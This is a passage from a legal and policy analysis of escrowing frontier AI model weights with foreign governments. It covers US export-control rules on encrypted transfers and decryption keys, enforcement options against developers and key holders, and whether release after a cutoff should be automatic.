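Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending encrypted technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of April 2026, lists them in section 734.18:

- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it all the way from the sender to the intended recipient.
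- The encryption meets a US government standard, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The second condition is awkward for an escrow because it requires that "the means of decryption are not provided to any third party". Nine key holders who can together rebuild the file key are arguably such third parties. If the developer has first locked the file key to the beneficiary, the key holders can't decrypt anything by themselves, so the double lock may help legally as well as technically. It doesn't fully resolve the problem, because the exemption was written for people sending files to each other, not for a key whose release depends on a future event. Praxis might also fail the third condition at its published settings, because US government guidance calls for at least 112 bits of security and Praxis provides 100.

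Under section 734.19, if sending technology or software would need a licence, so does sending "access information", such as a decryption key, when the sender knows that this will release the material without the required licence. Under section 734.15, causing such a release needs authorisation even if the person releases the material to themselves, so a beneficiary that used its own private key to finish the decryption would also be covered.

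Whether any of this applies to model weights depends on whether weights need a licence in the first place. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list, under the number 4E091. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). (The same rule amended the part of the regulations that contains the sections on encryption and keys, so a developer should check their current wording.)

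Unlisted American weights are probably still "subject to" the regulations, which cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin elsewhere. But unlisted items usually need no licence for export to most friendly countries, so under ordinary circumstances a developer could probably lawfully deposit encrypted weights with the government of Japan or Brazil.

The difficulty comes on the day of the cutoff, when the government can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did in June. A neighbouring paragraph of section 734.19 describes almost the same situation for software licence keys. If the original export needed no licence but the government later imposes a requirement, any key sent after that date needs a licence. It is unclear whether a decryption key for weights counts as a software key, but the general rule on access information suggests that it would need a licence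 too.

The government would have a stronger legal case against an escrow than it had in June. BIS's earlier view that remote use of software is not an export applied only if the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts. A user who receives a key to the weights falls outside that exception. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay that questioned the June directive accepts that access to weights is probably a "release" of technology.

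Publishing the weights for everyone might be easier to defend than giving a key to one ally, because the regulations exempt published information and software.

### Forbidding, ordering and punishing

A government that objects to an escrow has its best chance to stop it before the deposit. It could send the developer a letter that requires a licence for the weights and names the escrow as a way of exporting them. The developer could reply that the encrypted file is exempt, but few companies would risk a criminal case over an untested reading of the rules. The developer could also argue that weights are speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are. A free-speech claim looks weak for an escrow anyway, since the developer is sending the weights in secret to a foreign government.

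After the deposit, the government can turn to the key holders. An American holder would presumably obey an order to keep its share. American police cannot reach a Swiss holder, but because the weights are of US origin, US law may treat the release of its share as an unlicensed transfer. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also bar a foreign institution from receiving American goods, which would be a serious threat to most banks and universities. The regulations expressly leave foreign law in force, so a Swiss court could order the holder to release a share that the US government had ordered it to keep.

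Reporters should be in a safer position, because a statement that a ministry has lost access to a model contains no technology. But if a reporter's signature also decrypts the weights, it is hard to distinguish from access information, and the signer would know what it does. Separating reporters from key holders is less elegant than signature-based encryption, but it lets reporters say truthfully that they only described what happened.

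With Praxis there may be no key holders left to threaten, but authorities could still punish the developer, who built the release mechanism, and the panel, which signed the report that completed the proof. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew, when it deposited the weights, that an unlicensed release would follow. That would be difficult if a cutoff seemed unlikely at the time, and much easier if the developer made the deposit the week before an expected ban.

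The cleaner solution is for the developer to apply in advance for a licence that covers both the deposit and the later release of the key. The Commerce Department can revoke licences, so the beneficiary would want a treaty that limits this power. By signing it, the government would knowingly give up its veto, and it seems doubtful that an escrow for a frontier American model could last ten years without that agreement.

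### Whether release should be automatic

The argument for automatic release is that promises of access are least reliable when the beneficiary needs them most. If officials can reconsider the release during a dispute, they will do so under pressure from whoever ordered the cutoff. Automatic release removes their chance to reconsider. It may also prevent cutoffs, since a government that knows it will lose control of the weights has a reason to keep the service running.

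Credible escrow could also benefit developers, because customers who had it would have less reason to switch providers. An article in Lawfare argues that the June suspension damaged foreign trust in American AI providers and that this trust will be difficult to repair, even though access returned. It cites the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

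The argument against automatic release is that a cutoff is likely to come when relations are at their worst, and the model would be handed over without filters and with no way to recall it. In June, according to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaw had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. An automatic release would have given a foreign government the capability Washington was trying to withhold if Sacks was right, but would have done little harm if Anthropic was. The mechanism could not wait for the two sides to agree and still be automatic.

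Deterrence doesn't justify escrowing dangerous models. The threat of release deters a government only as much as the release would hurt it, so the escrow that best protects access would also do the most damage if deterrence failed. The escrow could also make a crisis worse, because a government that saw a 60-day countdown running on weights it considered a weapon might threaten the panel, or sabotage or strike the beneficiary's data centre.

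For a model that the developer would be willing to publish within a year or so, these risks seem acceptable, and dependable access justifies automatic release. For a restricted model like Mythos 5, the risks probably aren't acceptable. A beneficiary that wants such a model could ask instead for the previous generation, or for a version with weaker hacking skills. It would lose some of its cyber-defence capability in a cutoff, but its tax office and hospitals could keep working.
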